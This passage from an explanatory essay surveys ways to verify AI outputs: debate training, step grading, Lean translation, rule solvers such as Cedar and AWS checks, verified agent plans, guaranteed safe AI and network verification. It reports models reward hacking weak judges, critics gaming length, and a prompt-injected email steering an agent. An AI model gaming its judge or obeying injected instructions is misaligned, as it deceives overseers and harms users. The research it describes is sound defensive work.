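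Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers. The PCP theorem, which lets a reader check a rewritten formal proof in a few places, doesn't get around this limit because it needs written rules for each step. The 2023 debate paper notes that the theorem no longer holds when steps depend on judgments that can only be requested. Chen, Kalai and Xi use a single prover with no opponent, but their method works only if the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the judgments or the judgments have a special algebraic structure. It is hard to see why human judgments would have such a structure.

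### What happened when people tried debate

The theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator games. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information, instead of learning to be honest.

A simpler form of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic also commented on each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained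 the model with the correct answers.

Critics cheated too, by writing longer and longer criticisms when there was no word limit. They won almost every debate because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left critics less room to explain a subtle error. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show that debate can find a bad step in a long argument.

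People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. About half of them started with a false belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words.

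*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate helps on code and logic problems only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's statements instead of just summarising them. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. An obfuscated argument removes the critic's advantage, because even a critic that correctly identifies the answer as wrong can't give the judge anything to check.

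### Grading each step

Another approach is to train a model to grade each step of the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions, instead of rewarding only a correct final answer. They released about 800,000 of these labels as the PRM800K dataset, which researchers still use for comparison. A model trained this way can penalise a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

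Current models grade steps well but not reliably enough for long arguments. *LeanPRM* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The models labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs. If a typical proof had ten steps and the errors were independent, the best score would mean about 98% accuracy per step. A model with that accuracy would label every step of a 100-step proof correctly only 11% of the time.

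Repeating the check helps to some extent. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a system that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it correct, because a single reading often misses the critical flaw. The system scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. If each reading had an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, all eight would miss it about 6% of the time. But if each reading also had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, the system would reject about a third of correct proofs. Eight readings by the same model are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that can't identify why a step is wrong may accept it every time.

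### Translating steps into Lean

If a grader can't be trusted, people can try to turn each step into a formal statement and let Lean check it. *LeanPRM* does this to produce its labels. It counts a proof as correct only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. The review is needed because a translation can compile and still mean something different from the original.

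Translation success varies widely with the task and the method. As noted earlier, the best model on VeriContest translated 57% of program specifications correctly, and Claude Code translated 98.8% correctly on CLEVER. Steps in an argument may be easier or harder to translate than specifications. If a model translated each step correctly 57% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all of a ten-step argument right less than 1% of the time. At 98.8%, it would get all of a 100-step argument right 30% of the time.

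A failed translation is also hard to interpret. The step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the step may be correct but rely on a fact that Lean's library doesn't contain. Counting every failure as an error would reject many good arguments, and ignoring failures would let bad steps through.

Still, research on debate is a good example of why translation is worth trying. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem. Its definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the answers to others, when it should have used each claim's probability on its own. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Lean also rejected Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. For the 2023 protocol with varying judgments, the researchers wrote a complete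 Lean proof, and they advise readers who are unsure about a constant to trust the Lean version over the paper.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which Lean would check the mathematical claims in an argument and debate would deal with claims that depend on evidence and judgment. In the argument for the drug, Lean could confirm that 66 is a majority of 99 and that the cost calculation follows from the price. It could not derive the total cost for the next ten years until someone stated the price for each year. This would make the hidden assumption about the manufacturer explicit, but people would still have to decide whether to believe it.

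## Verifying decisions made under written rules

Many decisions are made under written rules, such as a company's rules about who may open a customer's file, a shop's rules about refunds, or a tax office's rules about what each person owes. Other decisions, such as whether a health service should pay for a new drug, are a matter of judgment. If people translate written rules into logic, a solver can check an AI system's decision against them, and nobody has to judge each step. The process has four stages.

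1. People write the rules as logical formulas, usually with a language model's help. They do this once for each policy.
2. For each case, a language model extracts the facts and the proposed decision and expresses them in the same terms as the rules.
3. A solver checks whether the decision follows from the rules and the facts.
4. If the decision breaks a rule, the solver returns that rule, and the AI system tries again.

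### A refund policy with three rules

Suppose an airline has these rules:

- *No-show*: if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the airline owes no refund.
- *Denied boarding*: if the airline refused to let the passenger board, it owes a refund.
- *Cancellation*: if the flight did not operate, the airline owes a refund.

The airline cancels Ana's flight, and its chatbot drafts a reply denying her a refund. The language model extracts the fact "the flight did not operate" and the claim "the airline owes no refund". Together these contradict *Cancellation*, so the solver rejects the answer and returns that rule. The chatbot changes its answer to say that Ana can have a refund. The solver then looks for a situation in which the flight did not operate, all three rules hold and the airline owes no refund. No such situation exists, so the new answer follows from the rules.

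Ben's flight operated, but the airline had oversold it and refused to let him board. *Denied boarding* gives him a refund and *No-show* rules it out, so the rules and the facts contradict each other. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the solver could prove both that Ben gets a refund and that he doesn't. The solver must therefore check first whether the facts are compatible with the rules, and report a conflict if they aren't.

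An, Bayless and colleagues found this conflict when they turned Ryanair's refund policy into logic (*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*). The policy begins with a broad statement like *No-show* and lists exceptions later, and the language model had not connected the two. Adding "and the airline did not refuse boarding" to the conditions of *No-show* removes the conflict, and Ben gets his refund. Other problems needed a person to decide. For example, the policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but is unclear about whether passengers who still travelled can claim one.

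The airline could have found Ben's problem before he complained, because its rules depend on three yes-or-no facts and there are only eight combinations to try. Larger policies have too many combinations to try one by one, so they need a solver. The system built by An and colleagues turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. Even if every variable were yes-or-no, the number of combinations would have 593 digits.

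### Exceptions in tax and benefit law

Laws contain many exceptions like Ben's, often many pages away from the general rule. If a programmer added every exception to the general rule's conditions, the rule would become long and hard to compare with the statute. Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, lets the programmer write exceptions separately and say which rule each one overrides. The general rule applies only when none of its exceptions does. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program stops with an error.

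*Catala* (2021) describes using the Catala programming language to write complex sections of the US Internal Revenue Code and the rules for French family benefits as code. It also presents a proof in F\* that its method of translating Catala into a simpler language is correct. The proof doesn't cover whether the Catala code matches the statute, so lawyers still have to compare the two.

### What Amazon's checks approve

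AWS sells the whole process as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for running AI models. By default, three language models translate each question and answer separately, and the system gives a verdict only if their translations agree. In AWS's example of a disagreement, one model might translate "5%" as 5 and another as 0.05. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* that the translation may contain errors, and promises a correct verdict only if the translation is right.

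A solver can find possibilities that a quick reading misses. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this isn't enough. With the full senior discount of 40%, the visit costs $35.75. But the park sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission to seniors who accept a 25% discount instead. With 15 credits, the visit costs $35.34. The solver found this combination and did not approve the chatbot's answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer.

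AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report a similar number for a different measure, which they call soundness. They tested the system three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand.

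| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that were not wrong approvals, out of all decisions | 99.4% |
| Precision | Correct answers, out of all approved answers | 94.4% |
| Recall | Approved answers, out of all correct answers | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts, out of all decisions | 42.4% |

A system that never approved anything would have perfect soundness. In 1,689 decisions, this one approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly, and failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct answers. An and colleagues accept this many missed approvals because a false promise of a refund can do harm, whereas the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person.

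A simpler method, in which three language models voted on each answer without formal logic, approved more than twice as many correct answers as the AWS system. It approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so about 8% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 6% for the AWS system. The AWS system has the advantage of giving the rules behind each verdict, which a person can inspect.

Correcting the rules by hand also helps. Several hours of work on the Ryanair policy raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 62 answers, and the researchers had used some of them while correcting the rules.

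### Permits and prohibitions in Cedar

In Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, each policy either permits or forbids something. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, so a forbid always overrides a permit, and Cedar denies any request that no policy covers. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof in Lean that a model of Cedar behaves this way and that the order of the policies makes no difference. The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. Working on the proofs exposed four bugs. Random testing, which included comparing the model with the Rust program that customers run, exposed 21 more.

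Rules with a fixed order of priority can still produce a result their author didn't want. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers but forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Forbid rules always override permit rules, so gold customers never get a refund. A solver can detect this by showing that the forbid rule covers every request the permit rule covers.

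A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a shop excludes limited-edition products from its bulk discount, then changes the exclusion to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition narrows the exclusion, though it may look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which did not qualify under the old policy, now gets the discount. The solver finds such changes automatically by searching for a request that the two versions treat differently.

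By default, Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, which is risky because a forbid policy with a misspelt attribute might not forbid anything. Developers can run a separate validator to catch such mistakes, and Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy accepted by their model of the validator won't cause a type error.

### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

Cedar can also control AI agents. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks each action an agent requests against a set of Cedar policies. But checking actions one at a time can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task, after it has done something it can't undo.

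The programming-language designer Erik Meijer wants agents to submit a complete plan, with a proof that it is safe, before anything runs. This approach is much like Necula's proof-carrying code. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise her email. One message contains instructions to send the summary to an outsider, and an agent that decides what to do after reading the message may obey them. Under Meijer's scheme, the agent has to write its plan before it sees any email. Even if someone has tampered with the agent's instructions, a verifier can reject any plan that sends inbox data to an outside address.

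The rules must also limit side effects. Meijer describes an agent that has to delete *foo.txt* and *bar.txt*. If the specification requires only that these two files be gone at the end, the agent can meet it by deleting every text file. Meijer therefore adds a *frame condition*, which requires all other files to stay unchanged.

*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) applies the same method to a car dealer's chatbot that someone persuaded to sell a car for $1. If the dealer writes down a minimum price for each car model, a solver can search the agent's plan for a sale below that price. Meijer would reject every plan that lacks a proof, even a harmless one, because an agent can easily write another. He acknowledges that companies must first formalize their business rules.

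Meijer had not measured whether planning ahead makes agents more or less useful. *Soteria*, a 2026 paper by Meijer, Desai and colleagues, tested a related system on 207 tasks, including airline bookings and shop orders. Under one airline rule, the agent must check that a passenger hasn't already flown before cancelling the reservation. If a plan omits this check, Dafny can't prove that the plan obeys the rule, and the agent has to revise it. A monitor then checks each action as the agent carries out the plan. The researchers counted rule violations on the 50 airline tasks as they added each part of the system.

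| Version | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan with ready-made, verified parts | 12 | 22 |
| Same, with a monitor on each action | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan prevented few violations, partly because an agent may not follow its plan. The monitor prevented every violation, but this was to be expected because it blocks any action that breaks the same rules the researchers used to count violations. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

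With Claude Opus 4.6, the system still completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, though it cost more than twice as much per task. The plans were short, with a median of eight stages when the agent could use ready-made parts. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that applied model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

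Other researchers check each action without a plan. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules in Lean for simulated shops, airlines and phone companies. Without the rules, their agents took at least 33 forbidden actions that changed the companies' records, and with the rules they took none. The experiment also shows why a failed check should return the broken rule. When agents were told only that an action had failed, they later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the blocked actions. When they also saw the rule and a hint, they completed 9.1% and made 27% fewer blocked attempts.

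Strict rules can also prevent useful work. In a separate test of resistance to malicious instructions, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### False facts and faulty rules

A successful check shows that a decision follows from the encoded rules and the stated facts, but the facts may be false. Suppose Ben had overslept but told the chatbot that the airline had refused to let him board. The solver would reason correctly and approve his refund. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the checks might approve the answer "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

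The remedy is to take facts from a source that the person or agent making the request can't alter. In AWS's Cedar examples, a customer's gold or platinum status comes from a signed record, which the agent can't change. But another example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the agent's own request. An agent that gave yesterday as the order date could get a refund for a year-old order, unless the refund software looked up the real date.

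Sankar and colleagues took most facts from the company's database, but they used a separate language model to determine from the conversation whether the customer had confirmed each action. The model sometimes produced false confirmations, so the Lean rules could be applied correctly and still allow an action the customer had not agreed to.

The encoded rules can also differ from the written policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires every relevant clause to appear in the encoding and every encoded rule to have a clause that justifies it. To check that a rule is justified, a language model describes it in English without seeing the original clause, and the system compares the description with the clause. People need similar help when they review rules themselves. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers,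 2025) presents a tool that summarises which requests a policy allows. The tool raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of a test about reviewing policy changes.

A check also doesn't show that a rule is fair. If the airline accepts refund claims only through its app, a solver will correctly reject every claim made by letter, including those from people who have no smartphone. Once the rules are in logical form, people can use the solver to search for two passengers who differ only in, for example, age but get different decisions. People then have to decide whether the difference is justified.

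### Words such as "vehicle" and "reasonable"

Some facts aren't in any database because they depend on what a word means. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but he asked whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, and that outside this core someone has to decide whether the word applies. He later called this feature of language *open texture*.

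A programmer could encode the rule as "if something is a vehicle, it may not enter the park". If a language model then recorded roller skates as a vehicle, a solver could prove that they may not enter. If the model recorded that they were not a vehicle, the proof would fail. The result would therefore depend on how the model had answered the legal question of whether roller skates are vehicles before the solver started. Using three models, as AWS does, wouldn't solve this problem, because their agreement would show only that they use the word "vehicle" in the same way.

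The park's managers could replace "vehicle" with "anything that has a motor". That would make decisions predictable, but it would be a different rule, one that allows bicycles and bans electric wheelchairs. In his reply to Hart, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller pointed out that even the core of a word's meaning can cause trouble. He imagined local people wanting to put a working Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so a solver would apply the ban, but a judge might ask what the ban was for.

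The airline would face the same choice if passengers had to claim refunds "within a reasonable time". AWS advises customers to avoid vague language and subjective criteria in the documents they upload, so the airline might write "within 30 days" instead. A passenger who spent 31 days in hospital would then lose her refund, although most people would probably consider her delay reasonable.

Alternatively, the airline could keep the word and have an employee decide the doubtful cases. The employee would record each decision as a fact, with a name and a reason, and the solver would check the rest of the claim. If 2% of 100,000 claims were doubtful, employees would have to decide 2,000.

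## Proofs about the effects of an AI's actions

An action can obey every written rule and still do harm. Suppose an AI system drives a delivery van on a street with a speed limit of 10 metres per second. A solver can confirm that 9 metres per second is within the limit, but at that speed the van could still hit a child who runs into the road. To prove that the driving is safe, someone has to define harm, describe the street and how the van and the child may behave, and show that harm is impossible or very unlikely under that description.

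### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part design for proving claims about the effects of an AI's actions. The design is meant for AI systems that could cause serious damage.

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what the AI system's outputs would cause.
- The *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable, for example "the chance that the van injures someone on this trip is below one in ten million".
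- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so nobody needs to understand how the system works inside.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part. Among world models, they place a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom, cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited higher up, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics above those. They rank verifiers on eleven levels, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and consider only the top three levels strong enough.

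The world model can include everything a person might do, so that the verifier must prove safety in every case. For the van, a pedestrian might walk or run in any direction at any speed up to some maximum. This avoids the need for a theory of psychology to predict what each person will do, but it can make the van useless. If anyone standing at the kerb might step out at any moment, the van can only pass people very slowly.

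Two of the paper's seventeen authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made stronger claims the year before in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. They wrote that physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". In their view, anyone who wants an AGI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

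Tegmark and Omohundro would enforce this through hardware. Necula's proof-carrying code lets a computer reject a program that lacks a proof, and they would extend the idea to AI chips, drones and machines that make DNA. They expected AI to discover useful methods, which other tools would turn into ordinary code with proofs. Most of the powerful programs people ran would be code of this kind rather than neural networks, which are too messy to verify. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave a toy example in which a program extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and a proof in Dafny showed that the code adds any numbers correctly.

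Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible, but a proof shows only that something is impossible in a model, as Fetzer argued. For example, the Rowhammer attack flips bits that can't change in the usual model of memory.

### Verifying the network itself

A neural network is a long calculation, so a tool can try to prove facts about it directly. The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it.

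Take a network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies *x* by a fixed number and replaces any negative result with 0. One neuron gives 2*x* and the other gives *x*. The output is the difference, 2*x* − *x*, so it always equals *x* and lies between 0 and 1. The method calculates a wider range:

1. The neuron that doubles *x* gives something between 0 and 2.
2. The other neuron gives something between 0 and 1.
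3. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

This range is correct but loose, because it allows for one neuron giving 2 while the other gives 0, which can't happen when both depend on the same *x*. The looseness grows with depth. If the output goes into another identical pair of neurons, the range becomes −2 to 4. After ten pairs it is −512 to 1,024, though the real output is still *x*.

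Splitting the input range helps. For example, we can prove that the output of a single pair never exceeds 1.5 by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5. When *x* is at most 0.5, the doubling neuron gives at most 1, so the output is at most 1. When *x* is at least 0.5, the doubling neuron gives at most 2 and the other at least 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5. But the number of cases grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 cases, while doing the same for the 784 pixels of a small grey image gives a number of cases with 237 digits. The best tools therefore also track how each neuron depends on the input, which in this example would cancel 2*x* against *x* exactly.

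An annual competition tests what tools for verifying neural networks can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 sets. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 25 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

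| Network | Size | Question |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Does its advice meet up to ten written conditions? |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Can changing each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range change the label? |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | Can changes to some or all of the inputs change the label? |

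The size of the largest network, VGGNet-16, is less impressive than it sounds, because some of its problems change only a single pixel. The problems for transformers, the type of network behind language models, use networks that had to be cut down to two or three layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16.

Even smaller networks can be hard to verify. One classifier, trained to be easier for tools to verify, labelled 85.4% of its test images correctly. The competition's winning tool could prove for only 60.3% of the images that the label would stay correct after tiny changes to the image. It reached the 1,000-second limit per image on another 14.3%.

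The tools also need checking. Claude Code wrote the tool that came second in about two months, under the direction of two researchers. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that a property holds, they usually don't know the right answer. They therefore include some problems with hidden counterexamples, and they award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

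A proof of this kind establishes little about the world. Even if no tiny change to a photograph of a stop sign alters the network's label, the label could still be wrong, and a sticker on the sign changes the image far more than the tiny changes the proof covers. The proof also doesn't cover what a vehicle does with the label. Some of the tools can analyse a network together with the equations of motion of a car it controls, but somebody has to supply those equations.

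### Verifying a guard around the network

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove properties of a simple guard placed between it and the machine. A *shield* blocks or replaces any action that would break a rule. A *simplex* design adds a simple backup controller and switches to it while the backup can still keep the machine safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, describes a version of this. Engineers don't have to prove that the main controller is safe, only that its next few steps will leave the machine in a state from which the backup can recover.

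Suppose the van's top speed is 20 metres per second, and a sign ahead marks the start of a zone with a limit of 10. The brakes reduce the speed by at least 3 metres per second every second. Once a second, the guard decides whether the AI may drive for one more second.

1. Slowing from 20 to 10 takes at most (20² − 10²)/(2 × 3) = 50 metres.
2. In one second the van travels at most 20 metres, whatever the AI does.
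3. The guard therefore lets the AI drive only if the sign is at least 70 metres away. Otherwise the backup brakes to 10 and holds that speed.

If the sign is 70 metres away and the AI drives at full speed, 50 metres remain a second later, which is just enough to brake. If the sign is 75 metres away, the backup takes over at 55 metres and finishes braking with 5 metres to spare. The proof is a few lines long and holds for any AI system, including one that is trying to speed.

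Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the van by only 2 metres per second every second. The backup again takes over at 55 metres, but the van passes the sign at 13.4 metres per second. The guard worked as designed and every step of the proof was valid, but the proof's assumption about the brakes was false.

An engineer could assume the weaker brakes from the start. Braking would then take up to 75 metres, so the guard would have to intervene at 95 metres, and the van would be safe on wet and dry roads. On ice, where the brakes might achieve only 0.5, the guard would have to intervene at 320 metres. A more cautious assumption covers more conditions but leaves the AI in control less of the time.

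The backup also has to suit the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe.

### How a wrong model limits the guarantee

Suppose someone proves that the probability of harm is at most *p* if the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability *q*. Then the total probability of harm is at most *p* + *q*. The chance that the model is right and harm happens anyway is at most *p*. The proof doesn't cover the case where the model is wrong, so we have to allow for harm every time the model is wrong, which adds at most *q*.

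If *p* is one in a billion and there is a 1% chance of unexpected ice, the bound is 1.0000001%. A better proof that reduced *p* to zero would barely change the bound, but a sensor that detected half of the icy roads would nearly halve it.

The problem gets worse over time because small chances of error add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan with one-second steps, where the model has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step. A proof then guarantees safety with a probability of 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day, and practically zero for a year. They therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

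Only evidence can show that *q* is small. To be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one trip in a million, testers would need about three million trips without a failure, and future trips would have to resemble the tests. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. An AI system that searches for the fastest route could also find conditions in which the model is wrong, just as Tan's model found gaps in its Dafny specifications.

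As with seL4, people can still see from the proof which assumptions to test. They can measure the van's brakes on ice without knowing anything about the network, and the measurements remain valid when the company installs a new AI system.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that such proofs won't protect people from the AI dangers that worry researchers most. One of his examples is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that the landing software contained no bugs, but it didn't cover whether the landing would succeed, or even whether a faulty transistor would make the software fail. Ammann's reply quotes Dickson's main objections.

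Living things are much harder to model than a spacecraft. According to Ammann's summary, Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A model also needs accurate data about its starting point, and nobody can collect that data for a human body. People's minds are no easier to model, so Dickson doesn't expect to see a chatbot with a proof that it will never misinform anyone. If only a superintelligent AI could build the necessary models, they wouldn't exist until after that AI was running, which would be too late.

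Dickson also says that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the programme that Ammann directs, replied that the 2024 paper offers only a measurable bound on the risk. That is true, but Dickson's description does fit Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of an AGI that never lies.

Ammann mainly replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This check is cautious, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

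This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, but model error is still a problem. Suppose a virus has 30 proteins, human cells have 5,000 on their surfaces, and the verdict on each pair has a one in a million chance of being wrong. There are 150,000 pairs, so the chance of at least one wrong verdict could be as high as 15%. The check would also miss DNA that codes for a poison. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond present abilities.

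In the comments on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called it "risible" to claim that a cautious model could also be precise enough to be useful. Another asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology. The post doesn't answer that question. It says the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for fields that scientists already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

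Ammann also wants a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they disagree. Every guarantee here depends on a model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong, although the critic who used the word "risible" replied that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The monitor has to detect the error in time, though. If the van's monitor first detected that the road was wet when the backup braked at 55 metres, the van would still pass the sign too fast.

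Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that the machine is the right one and nobody has altered it, but they wouldn't reveal a manufacturing defect.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas planned by any research funder is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

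The programme has changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI models because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

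In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

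ARIA's stated reasons for the move are the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better security. It doesn't say that modelling the physical world proved too hard, but the move shifts the programme towards problems where the world model mostly describes a computer, a kind of model that people already know how to write.

### Where the conditions hold

A useful proof about the world requires a well-tested model, limits on how far reality can differ from it, sensors that measure the relevant facts, and a definition of harm that people can write down. A system that may leave its safe range also needs a reliable fallback.

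Software comes closest to meeting these conditions. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The verified components, which included seL4, withstood the attacks. Some control systems in aircraft, trains and cars also qualify, because engineers know the equations of motion and can restrict where the machine operates. These proofs cover particular functions, such as keeping a controller within set limits, but not everything that could go wrong on a journey.

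Electricity grids and supply chains are plausible candidates for such proofs. A team funded by ARIA has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but it is still building and testing its AI tools with companies. DNA screening is not yet a candidate because nobody has a reliable enough model of which sequences cause harm. Even Ammann considers a formal specification of safety out of reach for open conversation with people.
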